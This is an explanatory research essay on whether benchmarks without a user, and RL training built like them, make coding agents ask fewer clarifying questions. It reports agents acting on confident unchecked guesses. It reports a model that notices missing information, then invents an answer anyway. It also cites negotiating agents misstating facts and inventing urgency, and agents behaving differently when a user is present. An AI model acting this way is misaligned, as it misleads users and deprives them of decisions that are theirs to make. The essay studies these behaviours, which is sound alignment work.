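# Whether benchmarks without a user make deployed AI agents less likely to ask

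## The causal claim and its rivals

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or send messages. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. Most agent benchmarks are non-interactive, meaning that the agent works alone, with nobody to answer questions, and receives a score for the result. In a product, the agent usually works for a person, who may have left something out of the request and could supply it in a sentence. Researchers disagree about whether tests without a user change how agents behave when they have one. Some think such tests, and training built like them, make agents less likely to ask clarifying questions and more likely to act on an assumption without checking. Others think developers train question-asking separately, so a model can score well alone and still check in with its user.

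### One issue with a missing requirement

A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, noticed that part of the library accepted a setting called `copy` and then ignored it. The user reported this on GitHub and asked whether they had missed something, but didn't say what the library should do. The developers could have made the setting work, but they chose to add a deprecation warning, a notice that the setting has no effect and will be removed in a later version. They worked out its wording in a discussion attached to the fix.

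The report later became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 software problems that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). An agent attempting it sees the report and the code but not the discussion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the hidden test passes only if the new code raises a deprecation warning in the developers' exact words. An agent that stops to ask what they want fails because it has changed nothing, and one that makes `copy` work also fails, even though that is a sensible fix. OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible, and only an agent that guesses has any chance of passing.

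Suppose one of the developers gives the same report to an agent running the same model in an ordinary coding product. The agent is missing the same fact as in the benchmark, but it can ask the developer whether `copy` should take effect or be removed, and a one-line answer settles the question. If it guesses instead and gets it wrong, the developer has to read the change, reject it and explain what should have happened.

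### How agents run, and how SWE-bench grades them

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs. The model works through a harness, the software and standing instructions that give it tools and determine how it may contact the user. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model instead writes a message to the user, which may be the finished answer or, as OpenAI notes, a follow-up question.

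In the basic loop, an agent that asks a question stops working until someone replies. In a non-interactive benchmark no one replies, so the grader scores the files as the agent left them.

SWE-bench grades with two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the developers' real fix is in place. The second passes both before and after the fix, and catches damage to other features. The agent sees neither group. After the agent finishes, the grading program applies the agent's edit, runs the tests and counts the task as resolved only if all of them pass. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and it doesn't measure whether the agent noticed a gap or stated its assumption.

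OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each one. For 38.3% of the tasks, at least one reviewer judged the issue seriously underspecified. OpenAI deliberately let one such judgment exclude a task, and thinks this strict rule removed some usable ones. The 500 tasks that passed the screening became SWE-bench Verified, but some of these also had gaps. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because hidden tests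 enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

Benchmark designers rightly treat these gaps as defects when the goal is to measure coding skill. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. But repairing the tasks doesn't give an agent any occasion to ask, because the description already contains what it needs. Faulty tasks create a more worrying incentive, since there is no user to answer a question and a correct guess earns full marks. Correct guesses aren't always luck, either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on remembered release notes for a parameter that the issue text did not explicitly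 require.

### Three routes from a benchmark to a product

Non-interactive benchmarks can affect deployed agents only through what developers do with them, and developers use them in at least three ways.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between candidate models or versions of a harness. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified became a standard metric in the release of leading models. Anthropic says evaluations give researchers metrics to optimize against, and warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." For example, a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's own team added questions that the model should answer from memory. Similarly, if asking never helps on any task in a test suite, developers who keep the highest scorer could unintentionally select against asking.

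They also train on tasks of the same kind. Post-training turns a text-predicting model into an assistant or agent, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, for leading models, as many rounds of several techniques. One technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences scores each response. RLVR instead uses a program to check the outcome of each task the model attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to successful outcomes more likely. For code, the program can run tests, so a developer can turn a SWE-bench-style task into a training exercise with very little work.

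Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench with 19,000 further tasks for training, drawn from 37 other code repositories, and trained two models on a portion of them. They used imitation rather than RLVR. Each model saw an issue and the relevant files, and learned to produce the patch that the human developers had written. None of the target responses was a question. It is much harder to know what current developers train on, because they don't publish their full recipes. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents shortened SWE-bench issues and a simulated user, a language model that had the full text and answered questions. Qwen 3 Coder, an open-weight coding model, would get file locations from this user and then search the code for them anyway, as if following a fixed routine for SWE-bench problems. The routine is an inference from transcripts, but it is the sort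 of habit one would expect if training on such tasks had shaped the model's behavior.

In the last and simplest route, developers carry instructions from the benchmark into the product. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends starting every agent prompt with reminders to keep going until the problem is solved, to look things up with tools instead of guessing, and optionally to plan. Together these raised the company's internal SWE-bench Verified score by close to 20%, which OpenAI cites as its reason for recommending them so widely. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the instruction to keep going. The guide also prints the full prompt behind its best SWE-bench score, in which OpenAI tells the model that it already has everything it needs and should solve the problem autonomously before coming back. OpenAI adds that the general pattern suits any agentic task. This is good advice on a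 benchmark with nobody to consult, but in the scikit-learn case it would be false to tell the agent that it had everything it needed, because it lacked a decision by the developers. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.3 Codex* includes a similar prompt, with instructions to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and deliver a working feature.

If benchmarks make agents less likely to ask through selection or training, the effect is in the model itself and would carry over to any product that uses it, whereas a product team can easily delete an instruction in the harness.

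### Three claims and what they predict

The coupling claim is that non-interactive benchmarks, and training built like them, make deployed agents ask less and act unilaterally more. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating this outright. It studies agents that fill gaps in a request with confident assumptions, and says that current benchmarks "actively encourage against detecting" this failure. It argues that the tests hide the problem, because an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that would have asked. It also argues that current training rewards completed tasks and human preference, and that neither reward penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

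Benchmarks without a user can miss an agent's failure to ask questions without having caused it. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with rewards for useful questions, and its questions improved. This shows that developers can train models to ask, but not that benchmarks had made them less likely to do so.

The decoupling claim is that developers train clarification separately, so benchmark skill and deference to users vary independently. Its main support is a statement in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026): "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks." Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks more often as tasks get more complex, but cautioned that the questions may come at the wrong moments and that product features may affect them. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman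 recommend a compatible practice, running small behavioral tests alongside the big benchmarks. One of their example tests checks whether an agent given an underspecified prompt asks a question instead of guessing.

None of this establishes independence. Anthropic says that it trains for asking, but not that this training fully offsets any pressure against asking from the rest of the process. Anthropic's statement and much of the coupling claim could both be true, since non-interactive training may make a model less likely to ask while clarification training makes it more likely. The disagreement is over whether clarification training is strong enough to offset the other effect, and whether it carries over to situations unlike the ones it covered.

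According to the common-cause claim, customers want agents that finish work alone, which leads developers to build such agents and researchers to build benchmarks for them, so both sides are wrong to treat the benchmarks as the cause. There is some evidence of this demand. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the figure passes 40% among users with 750 sessions. But users who let an agent run commands unsupervised may still want it to ask questions, and the experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Benchmark designers also have their own reasons to leave out the user. A test without people is cheap to repeat, and OpenAI adopted SWE-bench partly to assess the risk from models acting autonomously, which a helpful user would make it harder to measure.

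The three claims come apart if one imagines changing one thing at a time.

| | Developers add a user who answers questions to the training tasks | Comparison of benchmark scores and ask rates across models | Customers start to want more check-ins; benchmarks stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Deployed agents ask more | High scorers ask less, even with the same customers | Agents go on asking too little until tests and training change |
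| Decoupling | Little change, because separate training already sets the ask rate | No steady relation | Agents ask more once developers adjust the clarification training |
| Common cause | Little lasting change, because developers tune asking back to what customers want | High scorers ask less, but not once customers' wishes are the same | Agents ask more, and benchmarks with users follow |

Ask rate here means the share of tasks or turns in which the agent asks the user a question. The middle column is the easiest to fill with real data. Unless demand is held fixed, it is also the least useful, because coupling and common cause both predict that high scorers will ask less. The first column best separates coupling from its rivals, but filling it requires training a model twice.

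### Able to ask, inclined to ask, allowed to ask

People who say that agents "don't ask" may mean any of three things. The agent may lack the ability, so it doesn't notice that information is missing or it asks a useless question. It may be able to ask a good question but lack the inclination, and go ahead without asking. Or the product may not allow it to ask.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues separated ability from inclination. When their prompt required agents to consult the simulated user, the agents got useful information and solved significantly more of the shortened issues. Without such a prompt, they mostly asked no questions. The agents therefore seem to have had some ability to ask but little inclination, although most of the models were poor at telling complete issues from incomplete ones, which is also a matter of ability.

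The harness determines whether an agent is allowed to ask. *Agent IDE*, an independently modified copy of Codex's public code, documents a version in which the agent could use its question tool only in Plan mode, where it discusses an approach before starting. In Default mode, the harness rejected calls to the tool and the instructions told the model to work from assumptions, so even a model with excellent judgment about when to ask would have recorded no questions through it. Claude Code's behavior also depends on settings. The *Claude Code* entry in MIT's AI Agent Index likens it to a simple chatbot in plan mode, but says that with automatic approval on, it can take many steps without the user's consent and still ask for clarification as needed. A harness can also be changed to give the model more room to ask. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 still favors reasonable, reversible assumptions,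 but it describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

A sample run in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide shows that the three explanations can be hard to tell apart from outside. The entire bug report was "Bug: Typerror...". The model replied that this was "too vague for me to start debugging right away," but then began listing files instead of asking for the error message. Its reply acknowledged the missing information, but we can't tell whether it would have asked under other instructions, because this run used a prompt stating that it already had everything it needed.

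Evidence that agents ask too little doesn't by itself show that benchmarks are the cause. The agent may not have noticed that information was missing, or the harness may not have let it ask. If it noticed and could ask but wasn't inclined to, the cause could be preference training in which raters preferred complete answers to questions, or a developer's deliberate choice to suit its customers. Trinh and colleagues also found quite different patterns of failure in models from different companies, all of which face much the same public benchmarks, so something besides the benchmarks must affect how each model handles missing information. Showing that benchmarks are responsible requires knowing how often the same model would have asked, in the same product, if its developers had trained and selected it differently. Without that comparison, frequent asking doesn't rule out an effect of benchmarks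 either, because the agent might otherwise have asked even more often.

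## The incentive argument, step by step

The coupling claim starts from a calculation about one decision. An agent is given a task that is missing some information, and it can either guess or ask the user. Let *p* be the probability that a guess succeeds, *q* the probability of success once the user has answered, and *c* the penalty for asking, which accounts for the user's time and the delay. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0.

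### One decision, with and without a user

If success is worth 1, a guess with probability *p* of succeeding is worth *p* on average. If a user is there to answer, asking is worth *q* − *c*, where *q* is the probability of success with the answer and *c* is the penalty for asking. The agent should therefore ask when *q* − *c* > *p*. For example, if a guess has a 30% chance of success, an answer would raise that to 90%, and the penalty is 0.05, then asking is worth 0.85 and guessing is worth 0.30.

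On a non-interactive benchmark, the guess is still worth 0.30, but asking is worth nothing because nobody answers. Guessing is therefore the better choice for any *p* above zero, even one in a thousand. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the parallel argument about factual questions, where binary grading rewards a guess over "I don't know."

The rule for the case with a user can also be written *q* − *p* > *c*. Decision theorists call the left side the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing the answer than by acting now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates this directly. The agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, drafts some questions, simulates the possible answers to each, and estimates how good its best action would be after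 each answer. It then subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correctly guessed animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. If a question carries a penalty of 0.05 and its answer raises the chance of success from 86% to 90%, it isn't worth asking in the animal game, where the answer adds 0.04 to the expected score, but it is in the diagnosis task, where the answer adds 0.4.

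This argument doesn't favor asking in every case. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on simulated household tasks with hidden user preferences. When given examples of other users, its agent satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. A low ask rate is therefore a problem only if the agent goes ahead without asking in cases where *q* − *c* exceeds *p*.

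### From a score to a change in the model

If developers only choose between finished models, the calculation applies directly. On a benchmark where 10% of the tasks have a gap like the one above, a model that asks about every gap scores 3 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. That difference could easily decide which one a developer keeps.

The argument needs a further step when applied to training, because reinforcement learning can only penalize what the model tries. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive result become more likely,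 and the others become less likely.

For example, in eight attempts at the task above, one might ask a question and score 0, two might guess correctly and score 1, and five might guess wrongly and score 0. The average is 0.25, and measured in standard deviations from that average, each success is about +1.7 and every other attempt is about −0.6. Because training compares the attempts with one another, it penalizes the question for scoring 0, exactly as much as it penalizes each failed guess. Guessing is still rewarded overall because two of the guesses succeeded.

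If all seven guesses fail, every attempt, including the question, has the same score, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. When a guess succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of seven succeeds in 92% of groups, so training nearly always discourages the question. When a guess succeeds 1% of the time, at least one succeeds in only 7% of groups. Training therefore discourages asking least on the tasks where an agent most needs to ask. Most of the pressure against asking comes from tasks with gaps that the model can often fill by guessing, so the scikit-learn issue, where only the developers' exact wording passes, is probably a weaker example of the training effect than of the scoring problem.

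The pressure also depends on how often the model already asks. If it asks with probability *a* and otherwise guesses, the average pressure on asking is proportional to −*a*(1 − *a*)*p*. This pressure is about 25 times as strong for a model that asks half the time as for one that asks 1% of the time, and it is zero for a model that never asks. Non-interactive training can therefore greatly reduce how often a model asks if it already asks often, but only slightly if it hardly ever asks.

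Training can indirectly make asking slightly less likely even when none of the attempts includes a question. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how training affects each token, the word or piece of a word that the model picks at each step. Rewarding an attempt makes its tokens more likely and all the alternatives less likely, in proportion to how likely each alternative already was. Rewarding a guess therefore makes the model less likely to ask a question instead, though the effect is tiny if the question was already very unlikely.

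Failed guesses mostly don't push the model back towards asking. A penalty on one token raises the probability of the others, but *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that the largest increase goes to whichever alternative the model already prefers. For a model that rarely asks, that is usually another guess.

When every attempt in a group guesses, the training pushes on the first decision to go ahead roughly cancel under GRPO's averaging, but the pushes on later steps don't. If attempts that fill a gap quickly and move on pass more often than those that dwell on it, training strengthens the habit of filling gaps quickly. The fixed routine that Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspected in Qwen 3 Coder is roughly what such a habit would look like.

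An agent that stops asking also stops producing evidence about what it is missing. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, which presents a method for deciding when an agent should seek help. The agent can learn whether help improves its output only by getting it, so their algorithm sometimes seeks help at random even when the estimated value of help is low. Standard training has no such safeguard for questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the model in one GRPO run stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes, although some dialogues needed two or three.

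### Training with a user some of the time

Developers can put a user into some of the training tasks. Let *m* be the share of episodes with a user who answers, and suppose the model can't tell which episodes those are. A guess is worth *p* in every episode. A question is worth *q* − *c* in the episodes with a user and 0 in the rest, or *m*(*q* − *c*) on average. Asking is better on average when *m* > *p*/(*q* − *c*). In the example, that threshold is 0.30/0.85, or about 35%.

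This threshold assumes that an unanswered question ends the attempt. Suppose instead that the harness returns a notice that nobody is available and lets the agent continue with its best guess. An unanswered question then loses the agent only *c*, and asking is worthwhile when *m* > *c*/(*q* − *p*), which is about 8%. This small change to the harness removes most of the pressure not to ask, and it doesn't require adding a user.

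If the model can tell whether a user is there, the threshold disappears. The model can learn to ask when somebody will answer and guess when nobody will, and training rewards asking in the episodes with a user, however few there are. The benchmark score doesn't drop, because the model still guesses on the benchmark. The pressure from the episodes without a user also fades, because once the model stops asking in them, training has no questions left to penalize. This is the strongest form of the decoupling claim, and the incentive argument alone doesn't refute it.

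"Any share" describes only the incentive, and learning may still be slow. If one episode in a hundred has a user, the model can learn that questions work only from that one. Its questions also have to be good. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a baseline labeled Natural Behavior asked in 52% of the dialogues that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. It was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a method that never asked. For a model like that, *q* is no higher than *p*, so training with a user will also discourage asking at first, unless developers have already taught it which questions to ask.

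### Telling the settings apart, and carrying habits between them

Some evidence suggests that models respond to the presence of a user. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran seven negotiation games on eight models, with and without a simulated user behind the agent. Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user replied to everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you," the extra earnings vanished. But in dealing with the other side, these agents still misstated facts, invented urgency or strayed outside the agreed terms more often than agents with no user, in 3.7% of runs against 2.6%.

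This result doesn't quite show that models detect a user on their own, because the agents with a user had an explicit option to consult that user. They also started without the user's preferences, which the other agents received in their prompts, so some of the change may come from the missing information. Pan and colleagues studied only negotiation, and they didn't measure whether the agents asked at the right moments.

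Models also respond, though imperfectly, to being told the scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added the rule to each of 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models of the time declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but not nearly often enough. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

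In a product, the cue has to come from the harness or the conversation, and a developer can easily obscure it. If the product prompt repeats the benchmark prompt, as OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 encouraged, the model sees much the same words whether or not a user is there to help. Even a clear instruction may not be enough. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompted two Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way each had used least. The larger model did so in 11.6% of cases, up from 1.6%, and the smaller one stayed at 1.6%. Similar prompts to use decorative symbols worked more than 96% of the time on both models.

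A model that recognizes a user may still carry over habits from its solo work. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper about training models under special instructions, describes such spillover with a ratio *k*. This is the change in a trait without the instruction divided by the change with it, so *k* is 1 if training carries over fully and 0 if it doesn't carry over.

The same ratio can describe how far training without a user affects work with one. Assume that the model starts out equally likely to ask in both settings and that the pushes simply add up. Asking with a user then becomes more common when *m*(*q* − *c* − *p*) > *k*(1 − *m*)*p*. The left side is the push from episodes with a user, and the right side is what spills over from the rest. With *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05 as before, the share of episodes that needs a user is:

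| Chance that a guess succeeds | Full spillover (*k* = 1) | Half (*k* = 0.5) | None (*k* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 6% | any share |
| 30% | 35% | 21% | any share |
| 60% | 71% | 55% | any share |

Full spillover gives the same thresholds as a model that can't tell the settings apart. The real value of *k* for asking probably lies between the extremes. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that models trained under such instructions may learn to show a trait only when a contextual trigger is present, although some of the trait still appears in other contexts. Its experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample responses, so the results may differ under reinforcement learning.

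Spillover can also run the other way, with clarification training making a model ask on solo benchmark tasks. Each of those questions lowers its score by *p* on average. A developer who watches that score closely may respond to the drop by cutting back the clarification training, so benchmarks could reduce asking even at a company that deliberately trains for it.

### Options besides guessing and asking

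Real agents can also search the files, where they can often find the missing fact, and this raises *p* without taking any of the user's time. If a search raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%, the advantage of asking shrinks from 0.55 to 0.15, and if it raises the chance above 85%, the agent shouldn't ask. A model that gets better at searching should therefore ask less, so a falling ask rate in newer models is weak evidence for the coupling claim unless someone checks whether the models could have found the answers themselves. Searching the code wouldn't have helped with the scikit-learn issue, because the developers' decision wasn't in it.

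An agent can also guess and tell the user what it assumed. On a non-interactive benchmark, this doesn't lower its score, because the grader looks only at the work. The incentive argument therefore explains why a model might stop asking questions, but not why it might stop stating its assumptions. Song and colleagues profiled 18 models on everyday tasks with a simulated user. They found that most GPT and Claude models tend to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often fill gaps without asking or saying so, a difference that non-interactive scoring can't easily explain.

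The agent can also lower *c* by doing other work while a question is unanswered. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design for agents whose users look in only now and then, recommends keeping a question open until the user returns if the decision can wait.

The agent can also make an attempt that is easy to undo and let the user correct it. Suppose correcting a failed guess reduces the user's payoff by *d*, after which the agent succeeds with probability *q*. Trying first is then worth *p* + (1 − *p*)(*q* − *d*). If *d* is 0.05, the same as the penalty for asking a question, trying first is worth 0.895 in the running example, compared with 0.85 for asking. Asking becomes better once *d* exceeds about 0.11. Going ahead may well be right for a one-line change that the user can check at a glance, even when a guess fails 70% of the time, but the agent should ask before making a large change that takes an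 hour to review.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether agents notice this difference. They used two versions of a question-answering task, one in which the agent's first answer was final and one in which a simulated user could correct it. They counted both questions and corrections as clarifications. With a small Llama model, only the method that calculated the value of both asking and acting used fewer clarifications when corrections were possible. The other methods used more. They also found that GPT-5.4-mini, given an ordinary prompt, asked for very little clarification once its reasoning effort was above the lowest active setting. They think the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. A model trained mainly to finish tasks alone would be expected to behave this way, but the experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't show that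 training is the cause.

### When a wrong guess does lasting harm

Some mistakes leave the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Kiyani and colleagues mention agents that overwrite critical records or move money incorrectly. A correction may come too late, which makes acting before asking less attractive.

Let *h* be the harm from a wrong action, measured against a success worth 1. Guessing is now worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*, and asking first adds (*q* − *p*)(1 + *h*) − *c*. With *h* = 5, a guess in the running example is worth −3.2, while asking first is worth +0.35. Harm can also make asking worthwhile when a guess is usually right. If a guess is right 88% of the time, an answer would raise that to 90%, and *c* is 0.05, asking isn't worthwhile when mistakes are harmless, but it is when *h* is 5.

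SWE-bench and similar benchmarks give harmful mistakes, harmless mistakes and questions the same score of zero. A benchmark designer could change this without adding a user. If a wrong result loses *L* points and asking or stopping scores 0, guessing scores better on average only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*), the threshold that Kalai and colleagues use for penalized errors. At *p* = 0.3, any penalty above about 0.43 makes asking the better choice, even though nobody answers. The penalty also reverses the effect on training. With a penalty of 1, the eight attempts from the earlier example average −0.375, so the unanswered question, which still scores zero, is above average and becomes more likely.

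## Training experiments in which asking earns nothing

Comparing the same model before and after training that never rewards questions should show whether such training makes it ask less. The closest experiments measure abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer when necessary information is missing. Given a math problem that lacks a number, a model can write "I don't know," point out the gap or ask for the number. When every training problem has a solution, none of these responses earns a reward, just as questions earn none on SWE-bench, but a guess sometimes earns full marks.

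### Abstention after each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In a typical case, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The team made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in problems from standard math and science tests. A second language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

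The developers of the open model Tülu 3 released a copy after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see where abstention changed. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains by imitation. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. RLVR came last, on math problems and on instructions that a program can check. Over the first two stages, the model came to abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. The exception was questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the kind most like an incomplete bug report, where abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. RLVR then lowered abstention from its level after DPO. The team found consistent results with a 70-billion-parameter version.

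The incentive argument predicts the fall under RLVR but doesn't explain the earlier one, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't score the model's attempts. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the sample data contained few prompts with missing context, which would have left the model few examples to imitate. SWE-bench's own training set has a similar shortcoming, since every target response in it is a patch. Imitation alone could therefore make a model less likely to ask.

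The same team also tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were made from. The drop appeared even in math and science, the subjects the reasoning training was meant to improve. When the team let s1.1 reason for longer, it became more accurate, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of math problems and less often on another. These results are limited evidence about RLVR because both models learned to reason by imitating the solutions of stronger models, so they may have copied the habit of always answering instead of learning it from a reward.

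### Training on solvable problems only

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did the training themselves, which makes the cause much clearer. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems, all solvable. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply earned no reward, while a correct solution earned a reward of 1.

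The team tested the models on unanswerable questions before and after training. Refusals fell for all four, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models didn't refuse very often to begin with.

The training set contained no unanswerable problems, yet the training carried over to them, and even to factual questions such as where all aliens live. The models could instead have learned to attempt every solvable problem and still refuse the others. This is a form of the spillover that the incentive argument represents with *k*, and it suggests that *k* is above zero. But the spillover here is from one kind of question to another, and it might be smaller between working alone and working with a user.

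Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini created, for example, by deleting a condition. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these problems. The table compares the models after each kind of training.

| Model | Training | Refusals, unanswerable math | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, solvable competition problems |
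|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 81% | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 8% | 9% | 57% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 85% | 99% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 79% | 70% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary | 0% | 16% | 57% |
| | 10% unanswerable | 4% | 35% | 47% |

With the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems rose from 30% to 85%, which more than restored the lost refusals. The small math model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. A share of 1% did little for any of the models. The threshold for mixed training concerns only the incentive, and at 1% the models may have met too few unanswerable problems to learn from them quickly.

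The last column shows that accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on these competition problems, a loss that a developer might not accept. However, the test has only 40 problems, and the losses on the other math tests were mostly smaller. Faulty training data may explain some of the loss. When the team checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations, about 13% were unsuitable, so training may sometimes have rewarded a model for giving up on a problem it could have solved.

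### How deep the habit goes

All of these models are now old. The strongest models Kirichenko and colleagues used were GPT-4o and o1, and the ones Shi and colleagues used were small even by 2025 standards. Two papers from autumn 2026 found the same weakness in newer reasoning models, though again mostly small open ones, and both reduced it with further training.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if they found that it was. Relative to how well they answered solvable questions, the reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than the instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning versions usually mentioned the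 missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going.

To fix this, the team used a reward that depends on both the final response and how soon the model stops after first mentioning missing information. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and the first mention is in sentence *k* (not the spillover ratio), the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 earns about 0.63 if it abstains after 20 sentences and about 0.81 if it abstains after 8. If it guesses after 20 sentences, it earns about 0.13.

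Training with this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, with only a small loss of accuracy on solvable questions. But a plain accuracy reward also improved abstention on the same training data, about 60% of which was unanswerable. The main benefit therefore seems to come from including problems where abstaining is correct, while the efficiency term mostly saves computation.

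Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed only one training problem. The task is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before that. They gave a frozen copy of the model, but not the model being trained, a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. For each update, the model being trained wrote 32 new attempts at the problem. At each token, its probabilities were compared with the copy's using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(*p*<sub>model</sub>/*p*<sub>copy</sub>) over the tokens the model might choose. Each update reduced this divergence, and Li and Gu stopped after ten updates. The method needs no answer key, but it requires a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain.

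Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, handled 47% of unanswerable test questions correctly before this training and 86% afterwards. The questions included history and graduate-level science. The instruction alone raised the figure to 75%. Accuracy on solvable questions fell from 91% to 87%. When Li and Gu trained on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored, abstention didn't improve, so the missing rate mattered, not the topic or the extra training.

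In nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, the untrained model stated in its reasoning that something was missing. In 42.7% of those cases, it overrode that judgment and invented an answer. That works out to about a third of all the unanswerable questions and more than half of the model's failures. After training, the override rate was 4.5%.

But the model's ability to detect a gap hardly changed. Li and Gu fitted simple classifiers to the untrained model's internal activations to separate solvable from unanswerable questions. Given one question of each kind, the classifiers ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, and they did equally well on the trained model's activations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that in arithmetic, RLVR improved results by changing which outputs the model produces, without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning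 errors.

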